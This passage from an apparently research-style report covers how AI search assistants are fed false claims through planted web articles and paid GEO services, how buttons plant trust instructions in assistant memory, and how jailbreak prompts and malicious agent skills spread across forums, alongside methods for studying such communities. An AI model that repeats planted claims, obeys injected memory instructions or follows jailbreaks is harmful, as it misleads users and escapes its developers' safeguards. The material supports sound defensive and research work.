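Liu, Hong and colleagues tested this more carefully in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026). They first put 120 questions to ten AI search platforms, four mainly English and six mainly Chinese, and collected 17,211 citations. Some platforms relied heavily on a few websites. Baidu's Wenxin took 71% of its citations from its top 20 sites, compared with 21% for DeepSeek.

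The researchers then tried to post on 22 publishing platforms connected to frequently cited sites. On 15 of them, new users faced only low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting. An assistant may therefore present a page as evidence when only the publishing platform has checked it, and only quickly.

In April 2026 the researchers posted 27 articles, covering three subjects on each of nine publishing platforms. Each article contained markers, made-up names, phrases or figures that they could look for in later answers. They questioned all ten AI search platforms every day for a week. The percentages below count only answers from the day an AI search platform first cited one of the articles.

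| Subject of the articles | Platforms that cited one within a week | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating a marker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| An opinion on a much-discussed topic | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| An invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

Across all 1,004 answers, including those from platforms that never cited the articles, 17.5% cited one and 7.5% repeated a marker. The technique worked best where there was no other information to find. The invented product is the closest match to the Apollo-9, and only four of 85 answers repeated any of its distinctive claims. That result is much weaker than the one on television, but the researchers didn't use fake reviews or other signs of popularity, which a commercial service might.

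These results cast doubt on ByteDance's assurance about Doubao. Doubao cited the invented concept the day after publication and from then on cited the articles in 30 of 35 answers on the subject.

Where an article appeared mattered more than how many articles were posted. In another test, Liu and colleagues wrote five pairs of matching articles about obscure places and put one of each pair on a site that the AI platforms often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site showed up first every time. The most successful of the other sites needed 20 posts before any platform cited one, and a self-hosted blog with 40 posts went uncited for a week. The hot-dog article, however, needed only one post on a personal website. Perhaps the reporter's site was already well established in search engines, or perhaps no other page covered the subject.

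Publishing more posts brought more citations, but with diminishing returns. On one Chinese site, a single post received 24 citations across the ten platforms, while 20 posts received 128. The test used a different invented topic for each number of posts, so the topics may explain part of the difference.

The researchers deleted all the articles after 11 days, but Doubao was still citing the invented concept four days later.

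They also paid a GEO seller $14 at 18:16 to promote an imaginary scientific imaging technique. By 18:44 the seller had published 13 posts on five websites, and by 19:44 Doubao was citing one of them and repeating the invented terms. The accounts had previously posted about unrelated businesses, which suggests that the seller keeps established accounts to use for different clients. The purchase shows that a buyer can get a false claim into a chatbot's answer without knowing which sites the chatbot uses or having an account on any of them, but a single purchase can't show how often such services succeed.

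Liu and colleagues found 13 companies advertising GEO services, eight in the Chinese market and five in the English-language market, where starting prices ranged from $29 to $2,500 a month. Most offered to monitor AI answers and write content. Only a few openly advertised posting the content across many sites, which seemed to matter most in the experiments.

### Does rewriting a page work?

Much of what GEO sellers teach is how to change the web page itself. The idea goes back to Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), who wrote *GEO* to help website owners cope with AI search. They gathered 10,000 questions and the top five Google results for each. A model rewrote one of the five pages, and GPT-3.5 then answered the question using all five.

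"GEO: Generative Engine Optimization" measures a page's visibility by the share of an AI answer's words that appear in sentences citing the page. If those sentences contain 50 of the answer's 200 words, the page scores 25%. Another version of the measure gives less weight to sentences further down. Adding quotations, statistics and references to sources increased visibility by up to 40%. On Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine, changes to pages increased it by up to 37%.

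*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) reported much less encouraging results. It tested whether rewriting a page made a model cite it earlier, using about 1,900 questions and 16,000 documents in six areas, including news, books and shopping. Of the 54 combinations of nine rewriting methods and six areas, only three produced a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

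The largest gain came from putting a summary at the top of shop product descriptions, which moved a product up by an average of 0.36 places. Moving the original description to the top of the list of documents given to the model raised the product by 2.77 places. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because an answer can devote more words to a page without citing it any earlier.

Puerto and colleagues also found that the method's average gain shrank as more competitors adopted it, since one page can only move up if another moves down. Spam bloggers complained about the same saturation, and businesses seem to understand it. The founder of one Chinese GEO company told CCTV that its customers all hoped others would refrain from "AI poisoning" while doing it themselves.

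Later studies help explain why some advice seems to work. In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) gave six models pairs of product reviews that differed in a single feature and recorded which review each model cited first, over 252,000 trials. An odds ratio of 1 means the feature made no difference, and 5 means it made the odds of being cited first five times higher. Stating a price had an odds ratio between 6 and more than 10,000, depending on the model. A 2026 date instead of a 2019 one had a ratio of at least 14. Breaking dense text into sections had little effect, with ratios between 0.8 and 1.7.

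The very large ratios partly reflect the design. When two reviews are otherwise the same and the model has to cite something, a small difference can decide the result almost every time, whereas a real search brings up many pages that differ in many ways. The researchers work for Sprinklr, a marketing software company, but their findings don't simply favor the industry, since the paper includes advice against spending much effort on formatting.

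Chen and Koudas studied whether popular GEO advice, such as adding a list of frequently asked questions, led to more citations outside the laboratory. Over 90 days they collected 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about home internet and business software. In the home internet data, pages with such a list had 18% more citations than pages without one, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers compared pages on the same website. Websites that get a lot of citations anyway are more likely to have these lists, so a seller could point to real figures and still be wrong about the cause.

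Writing a page that closely matched people's questions was the only tactic the evidence supported. Among pages on the same site, a match one standard deviation closer in the title or best-matching paragraph was associated with about 15% more citations. But all the page features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages on the same site, while how often and how high a page appeared in its search results explained 32%. These are correlations, and the researchers recorded the searches after collecting the answers, but the results are consistent with the experiments using invented articles.

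The best evidence that rewriting can have a large effect comes from Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*. They created 80 fictional brands and published six versions of a product page for each, the original and five rewrites made by different methods. They then required ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to read all six pages and rank them. The page rewritten with CORE, a method that repeatedly revises a text according to how a model ranks it, came first for between 66% and 76% of the brands. If the text had made no difference, it would have come first for about 17%.

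But the advantage varied with the order of the links and the assistant used. On ChatGPT, CORE's success rate was 74% with the links in one order and 94% with the order reversed. On Gemini, it was between 24% and 29% in the same two orders. Claude, which received the text directly instead of visiting the pages, usually ranked first either the original or the version written by another method, E-GEO, and tended to rank CORE's version last.

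Kong and colleagues also gave the assistants the pages to read, so they didn't test whether an assistant would have found them. Before the final test, they had used ChatGPT's own rankings to improve CORE's losing entries. A marketer could do this too by asking ChatGPT the same question repeatedly, but would still have to get the page into its search results.

Someone monitoring a practitioner community should therefore take more interest in a list of sites that an assistant often cites, or an offer of established accounts on those sites, than in another page-formatting template. A tool that repeatedly rewrites text to improve how an assistant ranks it would also deserve attention.

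### Where honest optimisation ends

Practitioners have a reasonable case for GEO. Aggarwal and colleagues argued that AI search engines answer questions without sending people to the websites they draw on, and that website owners have almost no control over how their work appears. Much GEO advice would also help human readers. For example, Vishwakarma and colleagues tell companies to state their prices, include specifications, compare their products with alternatives and support their claims with evidence.

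But some of the same advice is easy to follow dishonestly. A recent date helps a page get cited, and changing the date takes much less work than updating the article. Adding statistics is fine if they are true, but in tests by Kong and colleagues, the instructions for one rewriting method allowed hypothetical figures. An automated checker flagged all 80 resulting descriptions for numbers that the product specifications didn't support. One included an "18% improvement in heat retention". These versions came first for only 5% to 11% of the brands on the three live assistants, so the made-up numbers didn't help much.

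Google updated its spam policy on 15 May 2026 to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". The policy had defined spam as deceiving users or manipulating Google's systems into ranking content highly, according to Search Engine Land, a trade publication. Sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) describes the change as a clarification that introduced no new rules. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google said it had already been enforcing the rules.

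Some people in the industry were less sure what remained acceptable. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade site, suggested that tips for getting a brand into Google's AI answers might now be against the rules. The policy gives clearer examples of spam, including hidden text, paid links meant to improve a site's ranking, and large numbers of AI-generated pages that add nothing for users. But the rule on mass-produced pages depends on whether their main purpose is to manipulate rankings, which is hard to judge from a page. Liu and colleagues say paid GEO is similarly hard to identify, because it can look just like ordinary marketing unless someone has evidence of the payment. They suggest looking for several signs together, such as near-identical posts on several sites within minutes, from accounts that have suddenly changed subject.

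A more practical test is whether users would object if they knew how a recommendation was produced. Few people would mind a company adding its real prices to its website, but most would probably mind if a seller had posted the praise through accounts that seemed unconnected to it, or if a summary button had inserted instructions about whom to trust into their assistant. Google's policy applies only to Google Search, so it would not cover a button aimed at ChatGPT's memory. Preventing that is up to the assistant's developer.

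Chinese regulators responded to the Apollo-9 broadcast by warning about "AI data poisoning". Two days later, Cheng reported that China had no specific regulations on GEO services. The State Administration for Market Regulation, which oversees advertising, had recently listed more work on digital advertising and AI-generated content among its priorities. Li Fumin, a researcher at Shandong University of Finance and Economics, argued that using GEO to promote fabricated claims is false advertising and unfair competition. Song Xiangqing, vice-president of the Commerce Economy Association of China, called for a law against deliberately polluting AI data sources and a "white list" of trusted ones.

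A white list would address the weakness that Liu and colleagues found, since many sites that assistants cite will publish almost anyone. It would also make it harder for small businesses and independent writers to appear in AI answers, and it would give whoever drew up the list a lot of power. This is a serious concern for the China Media Project, which describes the coverage of AI poisoning as part of a coordinated campaign that also warned of "hostile forces" and ideological threats. It argues that real harm to consumers can help the authorities justify excessive restrictions.

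## Getting access to communities and sampling them fairly

A team that wants to look beyond open forums and public websites has to decide which groups to study, how to get in and which posts to read, and each of these decisions can distort the result. The work has seven steps:

1. Write down the question.
2. List the venues that might hold an answer.
3. Choose a level of access for each venue.
4. Collect posts.
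5. Store them securely.
6. Draw samples to read.
7. Record the same facts about every post in the samples.

### Starting with a question

The evidence a team needs depends on its question. "How are marketers misusing AI?" is too broad, because almost any pile of posts would answer it. "Does anyone sell tools that plant instructions in an assistant's memory?" is better, and one good example is enough to answer it. "What share of posts about AI describe getting around a safeguard?" needs a fair sample, and "Did this method reach paid groups before open forums?" needs reliable dates from both. A team can find examples by searching, but it can't learn how common they are that way.

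The list of venues should include those the team does not expect to enter and give each one's language, size, price and entry conditions, so that readers can see what the study left out. A team will often learn of private chat groups only from a seller's advertisement. Recording the language matters because most of the GEO sellers that Liu and colleagues found served the Chinese market.

### Four levels of access

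The table compares the options for a team that reads and does not post. The ratings are judgements.

| Level of access | Coverage | Cost | Legal exposure | Risk of distortion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public pages | Sales pages, free posts, videos and shared code | Staff time | Lowest | None from reading |
| Free registration | Most of an open forum, but not its hidden areas | Staff time | Low, though the site's terms apply | Very low |
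| Paid membership | Lessons, templates and discussions in one group | $9 to several hundred dollars per group, often monthly | Medium, because of contract, copyright and privacy law | Low to medium, because the team becomes a customer |
| Informants or data-sharing agreements | What an informant saw, or what an archive holds | Interviews, or a licence application | Low to medium, depending on what people hand over | None in the group, but informants choose what to tell |

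A team should use the lowest level of access that can answer its question. Public pages are enough to find out when a plugin first went on sale, but they won't show what a $184-a-month group teaches in its tenth lesson.

Researchers can get posts through a data-sharing agreement, such as the one for the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive. Academic researchers can use this archive for suitable projects if their institution signs a licence with the university. This saves them from collecting years of posts themselves.

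The archive doesn't cover paid groups, but informants can describe them without the team having to join. Former members are probably the easiest to recruit, but those who left unhappy may be the most willing to talk, while members with a profitable method have good reason to stay silent. Interviewing several people who joined at different times reduces this bias. The team should ask them to describe the lessons rather than hand over copies, because sharing copies could break the group's terms or infringe copyright.

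### Reading, asking and buying under US law

The most detailed legal advice for observers is the US Department of Justice's *Legal Considerations when Gathering Online Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2020). It is meant for private security workers who visit forums where people trade stolen data and malicious software. Most marketing groups are much tamer, so the criminal risks it describes will usually be lower there.

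The legal risks depend mainly on what the observer does. Someone who reads and collects openly posted messages without replying faces "practically no risk" of federal criminal liability, as long as they entered the forum by permitted means. Logging in with a stolen password or exploiting a flaw in the site could break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Using an invented identity is normally lawful if the observer doesn't use it to commit fraud or another crime. Posing as a real person without permission or claiming to be a government official can cause legal trouble.

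Asking general questions adds little legal risk, but the risk rises sharply if a post seems to invite someone to commit a crime. Trading information is riskier still, because a researcher who gives technical advice about malicious software, knowing that it will help someone break into a network, could be guilty of aiding the crime. A team studying jailbreaks should therefore never post a working one to win members' trust.

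Buying malicious software without criminal intent is generally not a federal crime, though there are exceptions, including some tools for secretly intercepting messages. A pack of marketing prompts should raise fewer concerns, but US sanctions apply to any purchase. A buyer who pays a sanctioned person can face civil penalties even without knowing who the seller was, so the team should check the seller's name against the Treasury's sanctions list before paying. The check doesn't help much when the seller uses a pseudonym.

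The Department of Justice also recommends writing "rules of engagement", having a lawyer approve them, and keeping records of what staff did and why. Records made at the time can help investigators, who may otherwise be unable to tell a researcher from a criminal.

The guidance covers only federal criminal law, not civil claims, state law or the law of other countries. The owner of a marketing group would be more likely to sue for breach of contract or copyright infringement than to report a crime. The guidance also leaves some doubt about automated collection. In 2019 an appeals court held that collecting data from a public website did not break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act where the collector had not bypassed any access controls. A paid group has a login page and membership terms, so researchers observing one can take little reassurance from that ruling. Court decisions since 2020 may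 also have changed the law.

### Joining a paid group

Researchers who join a paid community give money to the seller they are studying. Joining 20 groups at $49 a month would cost $11,760 a year, and sellers could spend some of that on misleading advertisements. Each new account also raises the member count that sellers show to potential buyers. Researchers can limit these effects by joining for one month, refusing upgrades and not leaving ratings.

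Membership terms may forbid copying or automated collection. UKRI, Britain's national research funding agency, expects researchers using social media to follow the rules set by those who produce the data, if those rules fit legal and ethical guidelines. The University of Oxford's *Internet-mediated research* (2021) is more flexible. The university decides case by case whether researchers may break a platform's terms, and asks them to address ten points, including whether they could do the research another way, how much the public would benefit, and what could harm participants, the researchers or the university's reputation. Taking notes instead of copying lessons may avoid a breach, but it leaves the team without the original text to test.

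Joining under a false identity is deception even where it is lawful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internet Research Ethics* describes the line between public and private as much more complex online, although researchers have compared watching people there with watching them in a public park. The British Psychological Society's *Ethics guidelines for internet-mediated research* (2021) rely largely on what members expect, so researchers without consent should normally observe people only where those people "would expect to be observed by strangers".

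A fee alone doesn't determine whether members expect privacy. Someone who posts to the 30,400 members of AI Video Bootcamp can hardly expect it, but someone who mentions their debts in a group of 40 probably does. Hughes and colleagues did not seek consent from forum members, relying on criminology guidelines that allow this when a community is publicly accessible and the research is about collective behaviour. That justification is weaker for paid groups, which are less publicly accessible.

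The British Psychological Society advises researchers to consult a community's administrators or moderators before taking part without revealing who they are. In a paid marketing group, the administrator is often the seller, who could refuse, warn the members or remove the most revealing lessons. In that case, an ethics committee has to provide the outside check. The University of Oxford requires researchers to justify any deception, and sends a project for fuller review if participants would know too little to give informed consent.

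Sheffield Hallam University warns that an undisclosed researcher can disturb a group, and that people may no longer see the group as confidential once the research is published. Its examples include support groups for people with eating disorders, where losing confidentiality would be far more serious than in a group about selling templates. But confidentiality still matters in money-making groups, since some people join because they are out of work, and they may talk frankly about their failures.

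It makes sense for researchers to start with public material, then interview former members, then ask some owners for permission. Joining a community without disclosing the research is easiest to defend when all three approaches have failed and the suspected harm is serious, such as lessons on making sexualised images of real people. Even then, researchers should not post, send private messages or invent a life story.

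### Collecting posts automatically

Programs can continuously collect posts from public venues. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every hour for new posts on Reddit, Discord, the code-sharing site GitHub, X and security forums. On Reddit, it covers three communities, about ChatGPT, prompt writing and models that people run on their own computers.

PrompTrend first scores each post against a list of 127 terms related to weaknesses in AI models. A language model then assesses the relevance and potential harm of the posts that pass. To remove duplicates, the system compares prompts by meaning and treats two as the same if their similarity is above 0.85, where 1 is the closest possible match.

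Between January and May 2025 this produced 352 candidates. The software could read 312 of them and kept 198 after removing duplicates. Of these, 85 came from Discord, 62 from Reddit, 36 from GitHub and 15 from security forums, with none listed from X. Gasmi and colleagues write that the filters reduce about 2.1 million posts a day to 43,000 candidates and 2,800 unique vulnerabilities, which is hard to reconcile with a final set of 198.

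The design suits jailbreaks because its search terms come from security work. It would probably miss a plugin advertised as an "SEO growth hack" or a guide to mass-producing e-books. A version for marketing communities would need search terms from marketing, and someone would have to keep them updated. The Reddit collector also prioritizes threads with many comments relative to their upvotes, so it is more likely to find a technique that people argue about than one that few have noticed.

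PrompTrend covers only public English-language channels, and Gasmi and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated methods may circulate elsewhere. Collecting only public posts also misses paid lessons, private messages and the questions buyers ask when a method fails. Researchers can then date a technique only by its first public appearance, which may come long after paying members learned it.

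### Storing what the team collects

Forum posts can contain names, faces, earnings and admissions of wrongdoing. Hughes and colleagues kept their data on an encrypted server that only the project's researchers could use, and ran their language model on their own machines so that no posts went to a cloud service.

Replacing usernames with codes does not exempt the data from privacy law. Usernames are personal data under UK and EU law, and the University of Oxford notes that coded data still counts as personal under UK law if someone could link it to a living person. According to the British Psychological Society, people in Britain who discover that researchers are using their posts may have a right to stop it if the posts can be linked to them.

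A practical arrangement is to keep two copies. A locked copy holds the original wording, links and usernames, because a later test may need the exact prompt. The copy staff use every day has codes instead, and each account always has the same code so that staff can follow one seller across several posts. PrompTrend coded its sources in a similar way. Both copies should have a deletion date.

Deleted posts need a separate rule. The British Psychological Society thinks researchers can usually keep a post that its writer later deletes, if it was public when they collected it and they handled it properly. The University of Oxford, however, tells researchers not to publish a deleted tweet from a private individual without the writer's consent. A team can follow both by counting the post in its totals but not quoting it.

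### Choosing which posts to read

A team can't read everything in a large archive. Hughes and colleagues compared three ways of choosing from their 97,895 threads. They drew 300 at random, spread across forums and dates, and another 300 from across the subjects their topic model had identified. They also used gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that users can run themselves, to sort every thread into one of four categories about AI-assisted coding and hacking, or into "other". The sorting took four days and put 97.3% of the threads under "other", leaving 2,603 in the four categories.

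When the researchers read those 2,603 threads, they found that about 80% were relevant but that the model had almost always chosen the wrong category. They describe these figures as rough impressions. An earlier trial on 100 threads had looked acceptable, but it included fewer than five threads in the two categories the researchers cared about most, too few to reveal the problem.

The threads the model chose were longer, more detailed and more obviously about AI than those in the other samples. Taken alone, they gave what the researchers call a "wholly misleading" picture of activity, because they were overwhelmingly about coding, which the prompt had specified. The random and topic-based samples included uses of AI that were much more common but did not appear in the model's selection.

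The 80% figure also doesn't measure how many relevant threads the model rejected. A team can estimate this by reading a random sample of the rejects, but a small sample leaves a lot of room for error. If 300 rejected threads contained nothing relevant, the true share could still be about 1% (3 divided by 300, a standard approximation for 95% confidence). The Cambridge team's model rejected 95,292 threads, so 1% would be about 950 relevant threads missed.

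A random sample easily misses rare things. If one thread in 1,000 describes a particular technique, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no example of it. The remedy is to combine three samples. The random sample shows what is common, the topic-based sample ensures that small subjects are included, and the targeted sample finds examples of whatever the team already knows to look for.

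But the team can't simply pool the results. Suppose an archive has 10,000 posts and a model flags 1,000 of them as relevant. The team reads 200 flagged posts and finds that 160 (80%) are relevant, then reads 200 unflagged posts and finds that 10 (5%) are. Pooling the samples gives 170 out of 400, or 42.5%. The correct estimate gives each group its actual weight in the archive:

(0.1 × 80%) + (0.9 × 5%) = 12.5%

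That is about 1,250 relevant posts, of which the model missed about 450.

The Cambridge team's 2026 follow-up again combined three samples, but the model selected 548 of its 575 threads. The follow-up is therefore better evidence that a new practice exists than of how common it is. No sampling method can make up for missing access, because even a perfect random sample of an open forum represents only that forum.

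### A coding sheet for one post

Everyone who reads posts should fill in the same sheet. The example below is invented.

| Field | What to record | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technique | The method in one sentence, without the working prompt | Writes fake buyer reviews in bulk from product listings |
| Tool | The product and version | ChatGPT, version not stated |
| Aim | What the user hopes to gain | Affiliate commission |
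| Claimed result | The figure and the period it covers | $4,000 in one month |
| Proof offered | The kind of evidence, if any | Cropped screenshot of earnings |
| Price | The cost of the method and of entry to the group | $29, in a group that costs $49 a month |
| Date | When the member posted it and when the team collected it | 3 March 2026, collected 10 November 2026 |
| Source | The venue's code, the level of access and the sample | Group 07, paid membership, random sample |

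Coders should write "not stated" instead of leaving a field blank, so that nobody mistakes a missing price for a free method. They should record the claim and the proof separately, since a screenshot of earnings is easy to fake. They should also record the sample on the sheet, because the team needs it to weight the results. They shouldn't guess whether the technique works, since that is for later testing to determine.

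Two people should code some of the same posts independently. Simple agreement can be flattering when most answers are "no". Suppose each coder marks 10% of posts as jailbreaks and they agree on 90% of all posts. By chance alone they would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

(0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no more than chance, so these coders need clearer definitions.

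### Protecting people, and when to stop

Anyone can put a quoted sentence into a search engine and find who wrote it, even if the username is left out. Hughes and colleagues altered every quotation and did not name the forums. The British Psychological Society suggests paraphrasing and having several researchers check that the meaning hasn't changed. Sellers who advertise openly have less claim to this protection. The University of Oxford allows researchers to publish tweets from public figures and organisations without asking them. A team could reasonably treat a company's sales page the same way while keeping its customers anonymous.

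Staff face risks too, including harassment, identity theft and distress at what they read. They should use accounts and computers set up for the project, especially to open purchased plugins or templates, which could contain malicious code. The University of Oxford offers its researchers counselling and a check of what strangers can find out about them online. ASIS International (2026), an association for security professionals, recommends publishing as a group so that no single researcher becomes the obvious target. The Association of Internet Researchers has published a guide to researcher safety, which it describes as a response to growing personal, institutional and political risks (AoIR, 2025).

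Before it starts, the team should agree on what would be a reason to stop collecting posts. An ordinary reason is that several batches in a row have added no new technique to the coding sheets. This shows only that the current venues and search methods have stopped producing anything new. If the team wants to measure how common something is, it still needs to finish the planned random sample.

An observer should leave at once if members demand a working jailbreak or help with a scam as proof of good faith, if the owner withdraws permission, or if someone threatens a staff member. If a post reveals a computer crime that is under way or about to happen, the Department of Justice advises reporting it promptly to law enforcement.

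Sexual images of children need the strictest rule. Intentionally accessing or knowingly possessing them is a crime in the United States, and research into prompts does not excuse keeping a copy. UKRI tells researchers to assess beforehand the risk of finding illegal images and to consider their legal and ethical obligations. Anyone who comes across such an image should close the page, save nothing and follow a reporting plan that the team has already agreed with its lawyer.

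## Tracing how a technique spreads

A team with dated posts from several venues can find out whether paying members get a technique before everyone else, and how much earlier, by measuring the diffusion lag. This is the time between a technique's first known appearance in one venue and its first known appearance in another. The evidence here comes from open forums, invitation-only chat servers and public marketplaces, and none of it shows when a technique appeared inside a paid marketing group.

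### When two versions count as the same technique

People who pass on a prompt often rename it, shorten it or add to it. In *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured copying among 137,470 agent skills, which are files of instructions, often with code, that give an AI agent a new ability. They found that 14.6% were exact duplicates, but 66.8% had at least one near-copy, so searching only for identical text would miss most of the spread.

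A workable rule is that two versions are the same technique if someone who knew one would learn nothing important from the other. Take a prompt that turns product listings into fake buyer reviews. Someone who translates it into Spanish, or rewrites it from scratch to do the same job in the same way, has passed on the same technique. Someone who adds a method for posting the reviews through 50 accounts has added a second technique. The team should write its rule down before looking at any dates, because a coder who suspects that a paid group came first may count a loosely similar post as an early version.

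Software can then group the near-copies. A simple measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single characters to add, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Turning "trusted source" into "trusted sources" takes one change. Dividing that by the 15 characters of the longer phrase and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity of 0.93.

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a measure of this kind to compare 1,405 jailbreak prompts. They linked every pair that scored above 0.5, about 4,500 of the 986,000 possible pairs. A program then found 131 groups of prompts with many links inside the group and few to other prompts. Three other programs found between 127 and 140 groups, so the choice of program made little difference to the count.

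The cut-off score can matter much more. When Zhu and colleagues lowered theirs from 0.80 to 0.60, the share of skills with a near-copy rose from 66.8% to 89.0%. Programs may also group versions in chains, so that if A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up together even though A and C have little in common. The largest group in the skills study, built by following every link, contained 61,651 skills, or 45% of all skills, which can't all be one technique. Comparing each version with the most typical one in its group would break up most chains.

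Skills with similar text can also differ in whether they are harmful. Zhu and colleagues confirmed 22 skills that installed a data-stealing program. The closest relatives of these skills were mostly harmless copies of the same underlying skill, and only three of the links led to a copy that still had the malware. Software also misses some reworded techniques. On a test set of 300 pairs, the researchers' own method caught 46 of the 57 pairs that did the same job in a substantially different form, while an older text-matching method caught about 11. A person therefore has to decide which versions belong together, using the software's matches as suggestions.

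Any total depends on these decisions. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 confirmed malicious skills on ClawHub, a skill marketplace. The paper counts all versions of a skill once, but counts a copy separately if someone republished it under a new name or author, which it reports bad actors have done. The 76 skills therefore probably use fewer than 76 distinct techniques.

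### Working out a lag

Suppose a team saves a copy of a paid group's lessons every week. A method is absent from the copy of 7 March and present in the copy of 14 March, and someone posts it on an open forum on 2 April. The team doesn't know on which day the seller added the lesson, so it can only give a range:

- Shortest possible lag: 14 March to 2 April, or 19 days
- Longest possible lag: 7 March to 2 April, or 26 days

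Reporting the midpoint, 22.5 days, would suggest a precision that weekly copies don't allow. If the team had also checked the forum only once a week, and the method was absent on 30 March and present on 6 April, the range would widen to between 16 days (14 to 30 March) and 30 days (7 March to 6 April). When the shortest possible lag is negative, the team can't say which venue had the method first.

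The first place a technique is seen may not be where it started. The seller may have used the method for a year before teaching it, or bought it from a group that the team has never heard of. The dates in the example support the claim that members of this group had the method at least 19 days before it appeared on this forum, but not that the group invented it or that nobody had published it elsewhere.

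Joining the group late makes the lag harder to estimate. If the team had joined on 14 March, it would have had no earlier copy and could have said only that the lag was at least 19 days. If it had joined on 10 April, it would have first seen the method in the group eight days after the public post, and might have concluded that the seller took it from the forum. Original posting dates help where a platform shows them, but a seller may be able to edit an old lesson without changing its date.

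Stopping early also makes the average lag look too short. Suppose three methods take 10, 20 and 200 days to become public. A team that watches for 90 days sees only two become public and reports an average lag of 15 days, when the true average is about 77. The team should also report how many methods had not become public when it stopped.

Dates in existing datasets may suit some other purpose. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for jailbreaks, to reconstruct how popular each prompt was. The copies were made at irregular intervals during 2023, so the researchers estimated the votes in between by drawing a straight line from one copy to the next. They then treated the day a prompt's vote count peaked as the day it appeared. This was reasonable for simulating which jailbreaks people would be using,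 but a lag measured from those dates would start too late.

A venue can also seem to come first because researchers collected more from it. Gasmi and colleagues attribute 42.9% of "first-seen" jailbreaks to Discord, which is exactly Discord's share of their final collection. The figure may therefore reflect only how much material their software found there.

### Copying or independent invention

Zhu and colleagues found 1.06 million pairs of similar skills, 95.3% of them by different authors, but they warn that some pairs may come from people who arrived at the same solution separately. As evidence of copying, they accept explicit credit, the dates of successive edits, or a record on a code-sharing site that one project began as a copy of another. In one case, an author had removed all 26 code blocks from a security-testing skill and replaced much of the text with links, but left the original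 author's name in the file.

Marketing prompts rarely come with such records, so a team has to look for details that two people are unlikely to think of separately, such as a spelling mistake, an invented product name or a pointless step. Suppose 1% of people writing a prompt from scratch would include a certain odd phrase, while 80% of people copying the prompt would keep it. Finding the phrase in both versions then multiplies the odds of copying by 80. The evidence is weaker if both authors may have asked a chatbot to write the prompt, because a model can give different users similar wording.

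Even clear signs of copying don't show who copied whom, because both authors may have used a third source. The companies that planted near-identical instructions in AI assistants' memories could have done so without knowing of one another, since a public package supplied the wording. Independent invention is most likely when a method is obvious, such as asking a chatbot for an outline of a book and then for each chapter, or when a new product feature gives everybody the same opportunity on the same day.

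### How "Do Anything Now" spread in 2023

The most detailed record of a technique moving between venues comes from Shen and colleagues and is now three years old. They collected 15,140 prompts, dated December 2022 to December 2023, from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and existing datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, which fell into the 131 groups already mentioned. The researchers call each group a "community", meaning a set of similar prompts rather than people. The paper's title comes from one of the earliest and most widely shared groups, whose prompts told ChatGPT to play a character without rules.

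About 91% of the groups contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, only two accounts shared the prompts in each of these groups, on two sources, over 42 days. The 11 larger groups lasted 208 days on average, with 24 accounts on seven sources. The researchers suggest that whether a prompt spreads or disappears depends on how well it works, but their own tests only slightly support this. On GPT-3.5, prompts from the larger groups succeeded 68.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for a sample from the smaller groups, so luck, timing or the reach of whoever posted them may have mattered more.

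The "Do Anything Now" group first appeared in one Reddit community on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other Reddit communities or Discord about a month later. Groups tended to reach websites last, an average of 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord.

One group, which the researchers named "Anarchy", spread much more slowly. It started on Discord and took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Commenters on Discord had explicitly asked others not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. Shen and colleagues think the delay may have been intentional.

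This is the best available evidence that secrecy slows a technique's spread, but it comes from a single group of prompts. The researchers also found the servers through a public directory, so the secret was not especially well kept. Members of a small paid group might keep a method to themselves for longer because they have paid for it.

Techniques usually started on Reddit and Discord in the spring, but from September 2023, prompt-sharing websites supplied more than 75% of new jailbreaks, and some groups of jailbreaks appeared there first. A team that still watched only Reddit and Discord would have missed them.

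Some of this shift may come from labelling. Shen and colleagues counted everything that users of FlowGPT, one of the websites, had tagged as a jailbreak. When Piet and colleagues relabelled a larger version of the dataset, they found that only 938 of 2,674 prompts were jailbreaks reusable for any request. They discarded 1,036 prompts, all from FlowGPT, as role-play written for a single purpose. They needed a narrow definition because they were building a detector for reusable jailbreaks. Neither count is wrong, but a team comparing venues should use the same definition for all of them.

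The 23-day lag describes the past and is a poor guide to current jailbreaks. Many of the jailbreaks on the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied would stop working within 23 days.

### AI talk on the Dread fraud forum

Sundriyal and colleagues traced discussion of AI in general across nine fraud boards on Dread. They sorted the boards into six stages, from building tools to laundering the proceeds, though a given fraud need not pass through all of them.

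| Stage | What the boards discuss | AI mentions | Of which before ChatGPT | Share of posts and comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Hacking tools and infrastructure | 682 | 14 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen card data and card skimmers | 96 | 6 | 0.09% |
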